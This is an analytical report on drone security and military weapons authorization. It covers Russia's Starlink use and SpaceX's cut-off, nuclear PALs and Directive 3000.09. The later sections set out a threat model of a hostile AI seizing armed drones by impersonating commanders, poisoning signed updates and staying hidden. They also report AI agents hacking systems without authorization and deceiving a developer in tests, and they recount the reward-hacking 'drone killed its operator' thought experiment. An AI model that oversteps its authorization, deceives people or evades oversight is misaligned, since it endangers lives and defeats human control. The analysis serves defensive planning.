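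At first the Russians used Starlink mainly for communications and to send drone video to commanders. In autumn 2025 the Russian drone unit Rubicon began fitting Starlink terminals to large numbers of Molniya-2 drones, which let it hunt vehicles 20 to 80 km behind the front, according to Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink, so why did SpaceX wait* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) reports that the faster BM-35 also appeared with Starlink in January 2026, and that one attacked Kyiv on 26 January.

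Russia had earlier tried to guide drones through Ukrainian mobile phone networks. Ukraine responded by finding and disabling SIM cards that moved at high speed. It couldn't do the same with Starlink because SpaceX ran the network. Mykhailo Fedorov, by then Ukraine's defence minister, said on 29 January that his team had contacted the company.

SpaceX first imposed a speed limit on Starlink terminals. Jamestown Foundation puts it at 75 km/h, while Meduza says that a terminal restarted if it exceeded 90 km/h for two minutes. By Meduza's figures, a BM-35 flying at 150 km/h could still cover 5 km before losing its connection. The limit did less harm to Ukraine, whose Starlink-equipped drones generally flew more slowly.

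The second measure was a whitelist of approved terminals. Ukraine's defence ministry collected the terminals' details, and SpaceX disconnected every terminal in the country that wasn't on the list. In the ministry's *Ukraine rolls out Starlink terminal verification to counter russian aerial terror*, Fedorov called a whitelist the only technical solution.

Sources disagree about when the cut-off happened because SpaceX acted in two steps. A BBC report carried by The Star (2026) dates the whole change to 1 February, while OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, gives 5 February. The speed limit most likely took effect by 1 February and the whitelist on 4 or 5 February. Russian military bloggers reported the outage on 4 February, and Fedorov announced the next day that the first approved terminals were working and the Russian ones were blocked. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *How to complete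 Starlink verification* confirms that the first batch covered terminals submitted by the end of 3 February.

The whitelist also caused trouble for Ukrainians, because volunteers and soldiers had bought many of the army's terminals privately. Some feared that the government would seize registered terminals, and others had technical problems reconnecting them. In February 2024 Fedorov had said that cutting off Starlink near the front would be "catastrophic" for Ukraine's drones, which helps explain why the two sides shared the network for so long.

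### What the cut-off achieved

Ukrainian officers reported fewer Russian assaults and fewer FPV drones around Zaporizhzhia in the following weeks. Rubicon also stopped giving detailed locations for its strikes after 4 February. This suggests a real effect, but the officers are on one side of the war, and Rubicon may have had other reasons for withholding the locations. A Ukrainian spokesman said Russia had begun dropping more glide bombs in the same area, so these had replaced some of the earlier attacks.

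It is also unclear how many attacks had depended on Starlink. The BBC reported a widespread belief that a Starlink-equipped drone had hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region in January. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert who advises the government, thought the drones had more likely used a mesh network, in which each drone passes signals to the next.

A Ukrainian commander predicted in February that Russia would need about six months to find an alternative, and he was roughly right. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) reports that Russian operators had been steering jet-powered drones over Kyiv through mesh radios since late summer. When one hit a business centre in September, a second circled at almost 3 km, relaying the signal and filming the strike. The cut-off therefore gave Ukraine several months of relief and forced Russia to build its own relay network.

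SpaceX could do this without breaking any encryption or tampering with a drone, because a network's operator can refuse service to any terminal it recognises, however well the drone protects its commands. But if the drone and its control station encrypt and authenticate their messages end to end, the operator can't read them or send the drone its own orders.

### The limits on Ukraine's own drones

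In October 2026 Ukrainian pilots found that their satellite-linked drones suddenly worked only at much lower speeds. Ukraine said its access to Starshield, the military version of Starlink, had been restricted, making it harder to hit targets up to about 200 km behind the front and to operate air defences. Musk said Ukraine had broken Starlink's terms by using the civilian service for lethal attacks, and that SpaceX had closed this "loophole" (Cook, 2026, *Zelensky adviser slams Musk over claims Ukraine violated Starlink terms*). He also said the U.S. government controls Starshield.

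Beskrestnov replied that ordinary Starlink terminals couldn't have guided such attacks. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine cannot use Starlink for long-range strikes on Russia, Flash says* (2026) also reports his denial. The terminals don't work over Russia, and SpaceX limits them to speeds as low as 70 km/h over Ukraine. The jet drones that Ukraine launches with Starshield cruise at 300 to 400 km/h, according to Kommersant's *Маск выступил против превращения Starlink «в одну из сторон» конфликта на Украине* (2026), so such a limit would make them useless.

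Musk later suggested another reason in a post, saying that the restrictions were meant to keep Russia from shooting down SpaceX's satellites (Meduza, *Elon Musk argues that the threat of Russian anti-satellite attacks is a reason*, 2026). In November he denied that anyone had deliberately limited Starshield for Ukraine and said he opposed using Starlink in offensive operations. The drones clearly lost their connection at speed, but it is unclear from the public record whether SpaceX or the U.S. government made the decision.

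The table grades these incidents by what the evidence supports, with larger claims noted separately.

| Incident | Part attacked | Level of compromise | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| COS Project, February 2024 | Update servers | Block | Fair for the outage, weak for the claim that troops lost access to drones |
| Molniya-2 drones brought down, one in June 2025 | Probably the command link | Block | Fair, with video and a recovered drone |
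| 1001 firmware, July 2025 | Distribution servers and terminals | Block | Good, because the developers admitted it; no evidence of altered firmware |
| Malware in captured Ukrainian drones, 2025 | Firmware and technicians' computers | Block at most; command only claimed | Weak, from social media and a Russian channel |
| Gaskar, July 2025 | Company network | Watch and block claimed | Fair that an attack took place, weak for its effects |
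| Takhion landing, undated | Unknown | Block or mislead; command only claimed | Fair for the capture, weak for the method |
| Shaheds tricked into landing, December 2025 | Satellite navigation | Mislead | Fair for the method, unclear how many |
| Sudoplatov FPV drones, January 2026 | Radio link | Block | Fair, from the unit's own video |
| Russian use of Starlink, February 2026 | Satellite link, cut off by its operator | Block | Strong for the cut-off, fair for its effects |
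| Vampire with a flat battery, June 2026 | None | None, captured on the ground | Fair, because the Russian side itself reports the flat battery |
| Ukrainian drone "infiltrated", July 2026 | Video link | Watch | Weak, from one correspondent |
| Ukrainian satellite-linked drones, October 2026 | Satellite link, limited by its operator | Block | Good for the loss of service, disputed as to who ordered it |

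## Human authorization of weapons release

Armed forces often present the commander with release authority, who gives permission to fire, as the last safeguard on an armed drone. This gives less protection than the coded lock on a nuclear bomb, which keeps the bomb from going off without permission. A Reaper's missile will still launch if someone pulls the trigger without permission, so only the crew's obedience to the rules prevents unauthorized firing.

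### One missile from a Reaper

To identify a target before a strike, the pilot and sensor operator watch the video with intelligence analysts, who may be on another base, and compare it with radio intercepts and reports from troops. Software can keep the camera on a moving car, but people judge who is inside. If friendly soldiers are nearby, a trained controller on the ground usually directs the attack.

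A commander with release authority then gives permission, sometimes after hearing from a lawyer and seeing an estimate of the harm to civilians. The crew receive it by voice or text. No public description of the Reaper mentions a device that checks for this permission. The missile would still launch if a pilot fired without it, though the pilot would probably face a court martial.

Next the pilot selects a weapon, sets the master arm switch and pulls the trigger. In a crewed fighter, this switch can sit in the electrical circuit between the battery and the weapon. The Reaper's switch may be on a different continent from the aircraft, so the ground station has to send the switch's setting as data over the command link. The switch can stop a pilot from firing by accident, but software on the aircraft has to act on the message.

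Finally, the sensor operator holds a laser on the target and the missile steers towards the reflected light. The missile may fly for 20 seconds or more, and an operator who sees a child walk into view can move the laser to open ground. This is the strongest human control in the sequence, because a laser-guided missile has no other way to find its target. A satellite-guided bomb follows coordinates set before release, so its crew can't redirect it in flight.

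| Step | Human's part | Software's part | What enforces the human's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Crew, analysts and ground controller judge who or what is there | Steadies and tracks the picture | Procedure |
| Permit | Commander approves the attack | Carries the message | Procedure |
| Arm and fire | Pilot sets the switch and pulls the trigger | Sends and carries out the release command | Hardware in the station, software on the aircraft |
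| Guide | Sensor operator aims the laser | Steadies the laser and steers the missile | The missile's need for a laser spot |

### How nuclear locks differ

Designers of nuclear weapons put the barrier in the weapon itself, as a coded lock called a permissive action link (PAL). The lock interrupts the arming circuit, so the firing system can't get the electrical energy it needs without the code. It is deep inside the weapon, and a thief who tried to cut it out would probably ruin the warhead. President Kennedy ordered these locks in June 1962 for American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which were on allied aircraft with few American guards.

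Later PALs use codes of up to 12 digits and disable the weapon after a few wrong attempts. If a lock allowed ten guesses, a thief's chance of success would be

10 ÷ 10¹² = 1 in 100 billion

Some nuclear weapons have had less strict controls. British Trident submarines can fire without a code from London. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Minuteman missile crews used a code of eight zeros for years, though the Air Force denies this.

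A drone maker could copy the principle by giving the release circuit its own small computer, separate from the autopilot, that closes the circuit only when it receives a commander's code. An intruder in the ground station could then fly the aircraft but not fire its missiles. However, soldiers under fire get no help if the code arrives late, a drawback shared by keys for Predator video. The lock also wouldn't prevent an attack ordered by mistake, because a president who believed a false warning would send a valid code.

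### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Pentagon policy doesn't require a human decision before every shot, though many people believe it does. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgement hours before the shot, by deciding where, when and against what to use a weapon. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon system.

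A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular column of tanks counts as a specific group, but "any tank of this model" doesn't. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human input. It still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it.

| Weapon | Who selects the target | Status under the 2023 directive | Senior review |
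|---|---|---|---|
| Laser-guided missile | Crew | Manually guided munition, not covered | No |
| FPV drone that homes in on a vehicle its pilot chose | Pilot | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Supervised system that shoots down missiles attacking a crewed base | System | Autonomous, but exempt as local defence | No |
| Attack drone that searches an area for any tank of one model | Drone | Autonomous | Yes, unless waived |

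In the senior review, three top officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before units receive it. They check that it stays within the time and area the commander intends, and that it stops or requests the operator's input if it can't. They also check its testing, its legality, and its protection against tampering and hacking. An existing weapon needs a new review if a modification makes it autonomous, which a software update could do. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

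It is hard to tell how often the Pentagon has used this process. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon refused to discuss the process for any particular weapon.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The defence act for fiscal 2026 includes a section on notifying Congress about waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. Such notice should make it harder for the Pentagon to skip reviews without Congress knowing.

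The directive was still the January 2023 version in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews afterwards. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises one purpose as ensuring that the use of autonomous weapons respects the chain of command. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The deadline was 3 September, and it isn't clear from the public record whether the Pentagon met it.

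Senator Ruben Gallego feared that quickly rewriting the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy would limit testing and weaken human judgement. Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how he would reduce the risks to American and allied troops, in a letter first reported in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The Pentagon is also short of staff to apply its AI rules. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

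A Senate committee has proposed putting much of the directive into law. Its draft defence act for fiscal 2027 would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that records be kept of how it selected targets. It would also forbid using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would have the weapons checked by DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, which is shrinking and faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. Like the directive, the draft does not ban weapons that select their own targets.

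*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should also cover the software that combines sensor data and assigns targets. This concern is sensible because if the software picks the targets and a tired officer approves each one within seconds, the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous because a human has formally selected every target.

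### When people approve a false picture

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery also sent a "friend or foe" query and got no answer, probably because of a fault on the Tornado. The British inquiry found that the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence, and every step of the authorization was genuine.

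Ten days later another Patriot battery killed the pilot of a U.S. Navy F/A-18. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, describes it in *Army of None* (2018). The system displayed what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, and a headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready". Nobody gave an order to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The officer had not realised that the order would allow this.

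The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. The coalition flew about 41,000 aircraft sorties, while Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With more than 4,500 friendly flights for every missile they engaged, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to endanger friendly aircraft. Trusting the software might have made sense under heavy missile attack.

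*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) found a similar weakness in students doing a simulated flying task in a laboratory. Some students had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, they missed it about 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students who had only the instruments. When the aid gave wrong advice, they followed it about 65 percent of the time, although accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

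People differ in how much they trust machines. Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an aircraft-identification task for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, while those who knew least tended to distrust it slightly. Training can therefore help, though a small amount may do more harm than no training at all.

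False information can come from sources other than computers. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized fire, and two of his own Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that spots contradictions between sensors might have helped, but he opposes letting it make the decision because it can't judge people's intentions in the confusion of close combat. His mistake shows that human judgement can also fail when all the reports agree.

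An attacker who controls what the crew see could create such a picture on purpose. This requires more than altering the video, because analysts and troops on the ground may have other sources. It is much easier if the crew, analysts and troops are all watching the same feed.

### When someone else uses the crew's identity

An intruder who logs in with a pilot's stolen password could send release commands that the aircraft accepts as genuine. A password stealer like the one at Creech could capture that password if it reached the right machine. An intruder in the crew's chat could pose as the commander and give permission to a real pilot, who would fire in good faith.

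Military units use challenge-and-response codes to expose impostors, and a crew can check a caller's identity by ringing back on another line. Recognising a colleague's face or voice is no longer enough to prove who is calling. In 2024 Hong Kong police described a fraud in which an employee of the engineering company Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer and other fake colleagues.

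### When people approve the launch and the weapon picks the target

A person chooses a basic Shahed's target before launch, and nobody steers the drone afterward. When a drone uses a camera to find its own target, no person has chosen that target before launch.

In Ukraine, self-guidance usually covers only the last part of an FPV drone's flight. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the drone keeps following it after jamming cuts the link. At 100 km/h, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. The pilot's decision is still fairly recent when the drone strikes, but a civilian could reach the vehicle in that time and the pilot could no longer call off the attack.

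Armies have strong reasons to use this technology. Kateryna Bondar, a co-author of the CSIS paper, estimated in 2025 that it raised the hit rate of Ukrainian FPV drones from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so that each hit takes one or two drones on average instead of five to ten. CSIS describes automatic target recognition as routine in Ukraine, but reports that a typical FPV strike takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack.

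Some drones leave the choice of target to software. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets using an on-board computer. That month a Ukrainian general described a version of the Shahed with a thermal camera and a computer for recognising targets. Both accounts came from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia but had recovered hardware to study. A camera and a processor show that a drone could have chosen its own target, but not whether it did on a particular flight.

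CSIS is inconsistent about how autonomous drones have become. It states that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy and that the V2U comes closest, but later writes that Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems". Russian operators were still steering jet-powered drones over Kyiv by radio in autumn 2026, so Russia evidently still finds human pilots useful.

The longer a drone searches for a target, the less the person who approved its launch can know about what it will hit. At 150 km/h, a drone can search along 25 km of road in ten minutes, and that person can't know who will be there. The Ukrainian drones that hit the Rēzekne fuel depot in Latvia may be an example. If they misidentified its fuel tanks as Russian, Ukraine hit a NATO country even though it had properly authorized the launch.

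### The drone that "killed" its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the U.S. Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence missiles. He said the drone killed its operator because the operator sometimes refused permission to attack. After its trainers penalised that, he said, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. News outlets reported this as the result of an Air Force simulation.

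The Air Force denied that it had run any such simulation. Hamilton then told the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had organised the conference, that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run the experiment and wouldn't need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

The story is therefore not evidence about any real drone, but its logic is sound. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth one point each, and the operator forbids attacks on three. An obedient drone scores 7, while one that kills the operator and attacks every site scores 10. A 100-point penalty for killing the operator lowers that 10 to -90, but a drone that destroys the tower instead still scores 10. Real AI systems have exploited badly designed scores in harmless settings. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that played a boat-racing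 game by circling endlessly to collect points instead of finishing the race.

The story also assumes that the drone may fire unless an operator tells it to stop, a detail most retellings omit. If the drone instead needs a new approval for each shot and a separate lock enforces this, destroying the tower cuts the link and leaves the drone unable to fire. An order to stop is much weaker protection than a required approval, because an enemy can block the order with an ordinary jammer.

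### What people in the chain can stop

Human control is still a real barrier, partly because it takes time. The Patriot crew had a minute, which was too short to find out what they were shooting at. A Reaper can circle for hours while its crew ask for another source or wait for a better view. But the extra time helps only if people use it to check whether they are right. In August 2021 American forces watched a white car in Kabul for about eight hours, decided it carried a bomb, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. An Air Force investigation blamed confirmation bias, among other causes.

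Involving several people in the decision helps most when they have separate sources of information. If each of three people has an even chance of noticing a false picture and they judge independently, all three will miss it one time in eight. If they all rely on the same screen and the same mistaken report, the chance that all three miss it may be closer to one in two.

Manual arming limits what a remote attacker can do. Someone has to load a Reaper's missiles and remove their safety pins by hand, and an engineer prepares the explosive on an FPV drone shortly before launch. An intruder, whether a person or a hostile AI, can't do either through a network. This protects drones in storage very well but does little for one already flying with live weapons.

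People can also refuse to act on a warning, whereas software that acts on any valid input would pass it on. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few. He was right, and the system had probably registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches.

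Suppliers can also refuse. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions". According to Small Wars Journal, NSPM-11 now directs agencies to write contracts that bar suppliers from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. This protects commanders from a company switching off a weapon during a battle, but it also removes one of the outside parties able to refuse.

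## What these barriers would mean for a hostile AI

Suppose an AI system with network access and strong hacking ability pursues its own aims and tries to use someone else's armed drones. It has no body, so it can't load a missile, and it has no rightful place in the chain of command, so no crew has to obey it. To reach "command" or "fire" on the scale of compromise, it would have to get past encrypted links, air gaps and human authorization, get a transmitter near the drone, and rely on people to fuel, arm and launch it. An AI that an armed force had built into its flight or targeting software would have an easier task, because it would already be past several of these barriers.

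No public report describes an AI system attempting this. The evidence comes from hacking tests, incidents in which AI agents broke into civilian computers, and what people have managed to do to drones.

### How well AI systems could hack in late 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, built Zero Energy, a simulation of a research company's network with strong security and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed. As recently as April, the best result had been a first complete attack on a small, weakly defended network.

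GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. That is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would succeed 12 times in a row only about one time in 20. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). At that price, a hundred attempts would cost about $17,000. The models also formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. This matters for drones because their ground stations run unusual software, and an attacker can't simply download a known method for attacking it.

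The test conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, and a configuration error gave them more access at the start than it intended. Nobody was watching the network, so the test did not show whether the models could stay hidden or keep their access, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. AISI still calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools or a larger budget might improve them. It also lists the simulation's lack of cloud services as unrealistic for a company. An isolated military network may well lack them too, so in that respect the simulation could be closer to a military target than to a typical business.

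Irregular, a security company, worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on current commercial software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, but none at the hardest level. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. On evasion tasks, Astra scored 52 percent and Sol 51 percent. If the evasion tasks fairly measure the ability to hide from defenders, AI systems have become much better at breaking in but not much better at going unnoticed.

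Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. OpenAI's tests seem to contradict this, since SecurityWeek reports that Astra combined several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system. The testers probably defined "hardened" differently, and neither result establishes how well a model would do against a military ground station.

The test closest to controlling machines is Cooling Tower, a simulated attack of only seven steps on an industrial control system. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

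### The Medicare breach and other real intrusions

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent ran commands on the server without a password, read program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or passwords, or that it kept its access.

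The Medicare portal that an OpenAI agent hacked was public and held non-sensitive statistics, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The breach shows that an agent may break into a government computer without being asked, but it is much weaker evidence that an agent could get into a guarded network.

Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from four companies reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords. In one case, an OpenAI agent spent days breaking into the technology company Hugging Face.

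| Test or incident | What the AI reached | What still separates it from a military drone |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | Administrator control of a simulated company's research network | Active defenders, specialised flight software, link keys and armed aircraft |
| Irregular's challenges | Real commercial software and devices | Any protected command link, and the network around it |
| Cooling Tower | A simulated industrial control system | Initial access, which the test provided, and a real machine with people watching it |
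| Medicare portal | A public statistics server | Nearly everything, starting with a way into a military network |
| Hugging Face | A technology company's systems | An air gap or a guarded network, then everything behind it |

These agents seem to have been pursuing tasks people had given them, by means nobody had approved, so they were not hostile in the sense used here. However, OpenAI accepts that a model with advanced hacking skills could cause harm on its own if it were misaligned, meaning its aims differed from those its developers intended.

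Test results conflict on whether newer models overstep less. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI found Astra far less inclined than Sol to bypass restrictions. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra made unauthorized attacks more often than Sol. AISI had turned off the filters meant to block such attacks, and every scenario was simulated, so its result describes what the model attempts rather than what a customer's copy could do.

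### Encrypted links

Even with a million times the computing power of the earlier example, an AI would need about five million years to find a 128-bit key by guessing.

A hostile AI's ability to find flaws is a more serious threat. AI agents found the 105 flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot, and researchers testing AI models found the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026. Nothing public suggests that either discovery breaks an AES link with keys loaded by hand. The software around the cipher is more likely to be vulnerable, and a flaw in one radio model affects every radio of that model until that radio gets a fix. Manufacturers can use the same AI systems to look for flaws first and will often find them in time, but updating thousands of drones near a front is slow.

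Many cheap drones don't authenticate their commands at all. For those, this barrier hardly exists and the defender depends on the others.

### Air gaps

An air gap blocks the easy ways in that AI agents used in the summer of 2026, because an exposed password is useless without a connection to the computer that accepts it. It also removes most of the benefit of speed. In Zero Energy, the models could try something, see the result and immediately try again, but an attacker relying on a portable drive might get one result a day.

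Running many attempts in parallel would help an AI only a little, because each isolated network needs its own carrier and may be set up differently. The AI would gain more from preparation, because it could cheaply do much of the work for which Stuxnet's makers probably needed a large, expensive team. It would still need to know the target's exact equipment and software versions.

Malware could also include a small AI model that makes decisions inside the isolated network without reporting back. The strongest models run on data-centre hardware that a ground station doesn't have, so a model small enough to run there would be much weaker than the ones AISI tested. But small models are improving, so defenders shouldn't assume that isolated malware will remain as inflexible as Stuxnet.

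### A transmitter near the drone

Hacking skill can't extend a radio signal beyond the horizon. For a drone flying at 100 metres over flat ground, the horizon is about 36 km away, but hills, trees and weak transmitters usually make the useful range much shorter. An AI without its own transmitter would have to take over someone else's, and it would need many of them to reach drones along a whole front. Fibre-optic drones don't receive radio signals while their cable is intact.

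An AI's one real advantage here would be its ability to attend to many drones at once. Steering a drone with false satellite signals takes continuous attention, so a human operator can steer only about one at a time. An AI would still need radar or cameras to track every drone to within metres.

An attacker's need for its own transmitter largely disappears when drones receive commands through a mobile phone or satellite internet service, because the network provides one. Russia's use of Starlink shows that such links appeal to armies. The attacker would still have to get past the link's authentication, and the network's operator could cut off a terminal.

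### Human authorization

Impersonation is the most important advantage here, and there is some evidence that AI systems will try it. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra created fake identities. In a real test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deceive a software developer who was not part of the exercise, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Investigators found 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs with seven models.

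Many parallel attempts make impersonation more dangerous, but also easier to discover. As an illustration, suppose an AI contacts 300 people and each has a 1 percent chance of being fooled. The chance that at least one falls for it is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

If each person also has a 5 percent chance of recognising and reporting the deception, at least one report is practically certain. Deceiving one clerk into opening a file may be enough to start an intrusion, and this could happen before anyone reports the deception. Getting a crew to fire is harder, because the AI must reach a crew with an armed aircraft in the right place, and the crew must still believe the false order after calling the commander back on another line.

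An AI's speed gives it little advantage over people who are allowed to take their time, and an unusually urgent order is itself a reason for suspicion. Speed matters more in air defence, where a crew may have only a minute to decide. Requiring authorization doesn't stop an AI that can send release commands directly, because a Reaper's missile has no mechanism for verifying that a launch was authorized.

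### Fuelling, arming and launching

A hostile AI could not attach a warhead to a drone through software alone, so it would need people to do the work. It could deceive or pay them, or it could take over a drone they had prepared for their own side. The last possibility is the most realistic, and it limits the AI to drones that are already armed.

Manual arming protects drones less well when they wait, already armed, in launch containers. In Operation Spider's Web, people armed the drones and drove them close to their targets, but the container roofs then opened by remote control. Nobody needs to be beside such a drone at launch, so it should have a physical lock that no network command can open.

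### A Reaper, a warehouse of FPV drones and a networked fleet

A Reaper probably has the strongest protection of the three. Its link is likely to be well protected, mechanics have to load its weapons by hand, and two people watch it for the whole flight. Its weak point is the ground station, because the valid keys, the controls and the crew's identity are all there. Even if the AI succeeded completely, it would gain only one aircraft and a handful of missiles.

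FPV drones in a warehouse have no power, no connection and usually no explosives, so an AI couldn't launch them. It might have altered their firmware before delivery, but the drones would then misbehave one at a time as soldiers used them. After a few unexplained failures, the unit would presumably stop flying that batch.

The worst case is a fleet whose control stations and aircraft take updates from one server, as the attack on Quantum Systems suggests. If the AI could get a malicious update signed, the signature would be genuine, staff would carry the file across the air gap, and the AI could use the control stations' own transmitters. People would still have to arm and launch each drone. If 2 percent (an invented figure) of a 5,000-drone fleet were armed and in the air at a given moment, the AI could seize 100 drones at once, far more than any known hijacker has controlled.

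### Why shared points of failure matter most

The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose an AI has to pass three independent barriers and has a probability of 0.1 of passing each. Its chance of passing all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Now suppose that a single intrusion, with a probability of 0.05, would open all three. The total becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

or about fifty times higher. Making each barrier twice as strong, so that the AI passes it with a probability of 0.05, hardly changes this. The total falls only to about 0.050. Halving the chance of the shared intrusion instead reduces it to about 0.026. A defender with money for one improvement should therefore usually spend it on separating the barriers.

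Shared failures of this kind happen in practice. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes tests in which government hackers gained domain-level control at two organisations. An intruder at that level controls the system that manages accounts and permissions, so a single success gives access to many systems. Only one of the two security teams detected and contained the first intrusion.

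In a drone unit, the shared point of failure may be the update server, or a ground station that both holds the keys and displays the picture people rely on when giving approval. A separate weapon lock from a different supplier would stay closed if either failed.

### How long a seized fleet would stay usable

Once drones began attacking the wrong targets, people would probably notice within minutes. An FPV drone typically has less than half an hour of battery life, while a Reaper may have most of a day's fuel left. When that runs out, someone has to refuel and rearm the aircraft, and no ground crew would knowingly do so for a hijacker. Without accomplices, or robots able to do the crew's work, an AI would get one flight out of each drone.

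Defenders could shorten that time. A unit can switch off a captured ground station at once, which sends an uncompromised drone into its lost-link behaviour. A drone with malicious firmware may not respond to the loss of its link, in which case air defences would have to shoot it down. Cutting off a whole network takes longer. SpaceX's whitelist took effect about a week after Ukraine made its request public. A similar delay would be too long to stop drones already in the air, but the whitelist would stop later launches.

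An AI that only watched, or misled crews now and then, might keep its access for much longer. OpenAI took 83 days to notify Australia of the Medicare breach. It noticed the Hugging Face intrusion only well after others had contained it, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. AISI was quicker in July, when its security team spotted unusual data transfers on the last day of a four-day exercise, according to its *Incident Report*. An AI with hidden access would have to weigh each attack against the risk of losing that access.

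Even a short seizure could do lasting damage if a government blamed another country for it and retaliated. Finding out who was responsible can take weeks or months, as the Quantum Systems attack and the stray drones over the Baltic states showed, and a government under attack might not wait that long.

### Would an AI need to seize weapons?

Analysts at RAND, an American research institute, have studied the much more extreme question of how an AI might use nuclear war, pathogens or climate change to wipe out humanity, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who worked on the study with an engineer and a mathematician, describes it in Scientific American. They concluded that success was not impossible but would be very hard, partly because the AI would need control of physical systems, help from people it had deceived, and a way to keep running after the people who maintain it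 were dead.

Two of those requirements, physical control and human help, resemble the barriers to hijacking a drone. But causing extinction is far harder than seizing weapons. A hundred captured drones could kill many people without threatening the species, so RAND's conclusion offers only limited reassurance about drones.

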